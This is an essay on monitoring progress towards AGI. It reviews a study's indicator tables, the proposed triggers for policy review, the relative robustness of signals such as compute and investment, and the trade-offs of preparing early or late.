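The capability dispute is over whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up current methods or need fundamentally new ones. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so the informative test would be whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train also improve on tasks unlike anything in their training.

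The diffusion dispute is about how quickly AGI would change the economy. Sceptics of rapid change point to regulation, liability and the slow work of reorganising firms. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues instead that an AI worker would be much easier to take on than a human one, so low revenue shows that the models are not yet good enough. The essay puts developers' revenue four orders of magnitude below what firms would pay for true AGI. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, so the gap was nearer three orders of magnitude. The larger problem is that both sides can explain the low revenue. Sarma and colleagues accept that this dispute may not be resolvable step by step.

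The take-off dispute is about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level at key tasks, and whether outsiders would notice in time. The most direct evidence is the share of AI research done by AI, but even this is ambiguous, because developers may need more automation just to maintain the present pace as research gets harder.

The RAND table gives the state of each indicator in early 2026. The last column compares that with what was known by September.

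| Domain | What to monitor | Dispute | Status in early 2026 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Reasoning tests that resist memorisation | Capability | Well below experts on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Out of date: 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier |
| R&D automation | Share of AI research that AI does, and its part in new research directions | Take-off | Large reported gains in productivity, but humans direct the research | Still true, with much more automation |
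| Economic utility | Productivity and depth of adoption | Diffusion | Some workers gain, with no visible effect on the whole economy | Probably still true |
| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether capability still rises with it | Capability | $100 million to $1 billion per run | Hard to check from outside |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests relevant to national security | None directly | Limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Out of date for hacking, after OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face |

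Two of the five entries were out of date within about seven months. The first was doubtful from the start, because another chapter of the same study gives February ARC-AGI-2 scores of roughly 85% for one model and 70% for another.

Language models may have contributed to this slip. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the text, and the researchers say they had to correct outdated facts and invented references. They found no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction. Using these models is still a little awkward, because the text assesses how far to trust forecasts by people at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies that made them.

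Forecasts made at the time held up just as poorly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits a month-old prediction that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached half that in February.

The "what to monitor" column has lasted much better because it describes a kind of test rather than a particular one. A government that adopts the table should keep that column and update the status every month or two. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly.

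### Why compute and capital rate high

Sarma and colleagues also rate the signals that people use to judge whether AGI is getting closer.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | High | Necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and forecasters may share biases |
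| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | Current methods may stop working |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Experts disagree about how AI will spread |

(Scaling laws are the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data that go into training it.)

The ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not whether it can predict a date. Computing power rates high because it depends on physical chips and electricity, which researchers can count or estimate. Computing power for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity now doubles every seven months.

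Investment rates high as an indicator because companies lose money if they are wrong. In the AI boom of the 1980s, the most ambitious project cost about $500 million over a decade. By 2025, large technology companies were spending over $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure.

The high rating for capital seems to overstate its independence. Sarma and colleagues point out that the biggest investors often make the boldest claims about AGI, so the spending and the claims reinforce each other. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind a competitor, whatever it believes about AGI. Epoch AI expects capital spending by the largest cloud companies to exceed the cash from their operations by the end of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings or raise money, so a rise in interest rates could cut investment even if the technology kept improving.

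Dated predictions rate low mainly because nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly. One analysis of 95 past predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'. Predicted dates also change quickly. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how opinion swung towards early AGI at the start of 2025, away from it later that year, and back again in early 2026. A planner who changed her budget with each swing would have wasted a good deal of money.

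### Triggers without trip wires

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for revising plans that assume a long wait for AGI. Either AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically.

They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts will disagree about what a result means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically.

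But that history is also a reason to make responses automatic. If governments have repeatedly not acted on remarkable results, they may not act on the next one either. A commitment made in advance is harder to abandon when acting on the result has become expensive or unpopular.

It soon proved hard to tell whether the first of the two triggers had been met. On 10 April 2026, in *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) announced preliminary results from a new test as "evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* requires a model to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code and to reproduce its output exactly, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). METR and Epoch AI believe that a person would need between two and 17 weeks.

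There are good reasons to hesitate before counting this as a software project of several weeks, though it sounds like one. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the best model scored 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. MirrorCode also gives the model an exact standard to copy, whereas most software projects begin with people who are unsure what they want. In a discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's time horizons, a reply from METR's side conceded that MirrorCode was less representative of METR's existing tasks than hoped. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar distinction in its title, and estimates that AI can complete only much shorter tasks at a 90% success rate.

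The second trigger is just as ambiguous. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, about half the required share. But it at least "collaborated" on more than 90%, where collaborating means doing large parts of the task under close direction. Whether Anthropic has passed the threshold depends on whether "substantially automated" requires Claude to lead the work or only to collaborate on it.

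A government can largely resolve the tension by treating both as triggers for a review. A false alarm then takes up a few weeks of some officials' time, so the government can set the threshold low and tolerate some vagueness. On that basis, the April results should have been enough to start a review. An automatic ban or spending programme would need much stronger evidence.

A review can still lead to no action, and it may finish too late if AI is improving very fast. Governments could reduce both risks by naming the person who must call the review, setting a deadline of perhaps 30 days, and preparing the main options beforehand. If ministers then decide to do nothing, they should have to publish their reasons. Cheap and reversible steps, such as ordering further tests, could follow automatically.

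### Matching the response to the evidence

Sarma and colleagues advise basing security measures on capability and labour policy on observed economic effects. Evaluators therefore need access to unreleased models, so that they can test for dangerous capabilities before release. Support for research, talent and computing infrastructure should continue regardless of capability, economic effects or forecasts, because these take years to build and stopping and restarting is costly.

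The last rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much to spend or on what. A ten-year training programme for AI researchers is a much better investment if AGI is 20 years away than if it is three. So even policies adopted without waiting for a signal depend to some extent on when AGI is expected.

A hypothetical case shows how a security agency could use a signal to make a decision. The agency is considering a £30 million programme to secure hospital computers. It expects the programme to prevent £100 million of damage if criminals start using AI for serious attacks on hospitals within a year, and nothing otherwise. The programme is worth paying for if the chance of such attacks is above 30%. The agency puts the chance at 20%, so it waits for now.

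It then chooses a signal: an AI system breaking into a simulated hospital network without human help. It judges that this has an 80% chance of happening if serious attacks are coming and a 20% chance if they aren't, since real hospitals have defenders and criminals face other obstacles. Bayes' rule gives these results:

| What the agency learns | Chance of serious attacks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
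| Nothing yet | 20% | Wait |
| The system succeeds in an independent test | 50% | Pay for the programme |
| The system fails in an independent test | 6% | Wait |
| A developer reports success, but could produce a false success half the time | 27% | Order an independent test |

The same success changes the decision only when the agency can trust the test. Even then, a short review should check whether the simulated network resembles those in real hospitals. A labour ministry would learn almost nothing from the result, because it doesn't show that any employer is about to replace staff.

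### The costs of acting too early or too late

People often argue that governments should prepare for early AGI because preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, dangerous systems could spread without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will still have gained skilled staff and better ways of testing AI.

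Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to present problems. Badly designed regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source development and restrict AI tools that people use for defence. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. If a possible catastrophe is bad enough, people can use the argument to justify almost any amount of spending.

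They therefore favour measures that help in many scenarios, such as technical expertise in government and independent testing. Others have reached similar conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) describes a meeting where members of Congress and security experts discussed warning signs and "no-regrets" actions. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and to keep its long-term options open.

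The phrase "no regrets" is a little too reassuring, since even a useful testing institute competes with hospitals and schools for money. The idea also doesn't help with the hardest choices, such as whether to restrict the release of a powerful model, because a government may well regret either decision.

It is more useful to ask whether a signal would arrive early enough to act on. If a new system of unemployment support takes three years to build and falling employment gives only one year's warning, the government has to start two years before it sees the signal. Sarma and colleagues argue that a government can wait for job losses before making payments, but has to pass the legislation and set up the administration earlier. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for measures that are slow to build, fairly cheap and easy to scale back. It is much weaker for strict rules that a government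 could introduce quickly and would find hard to repeal.
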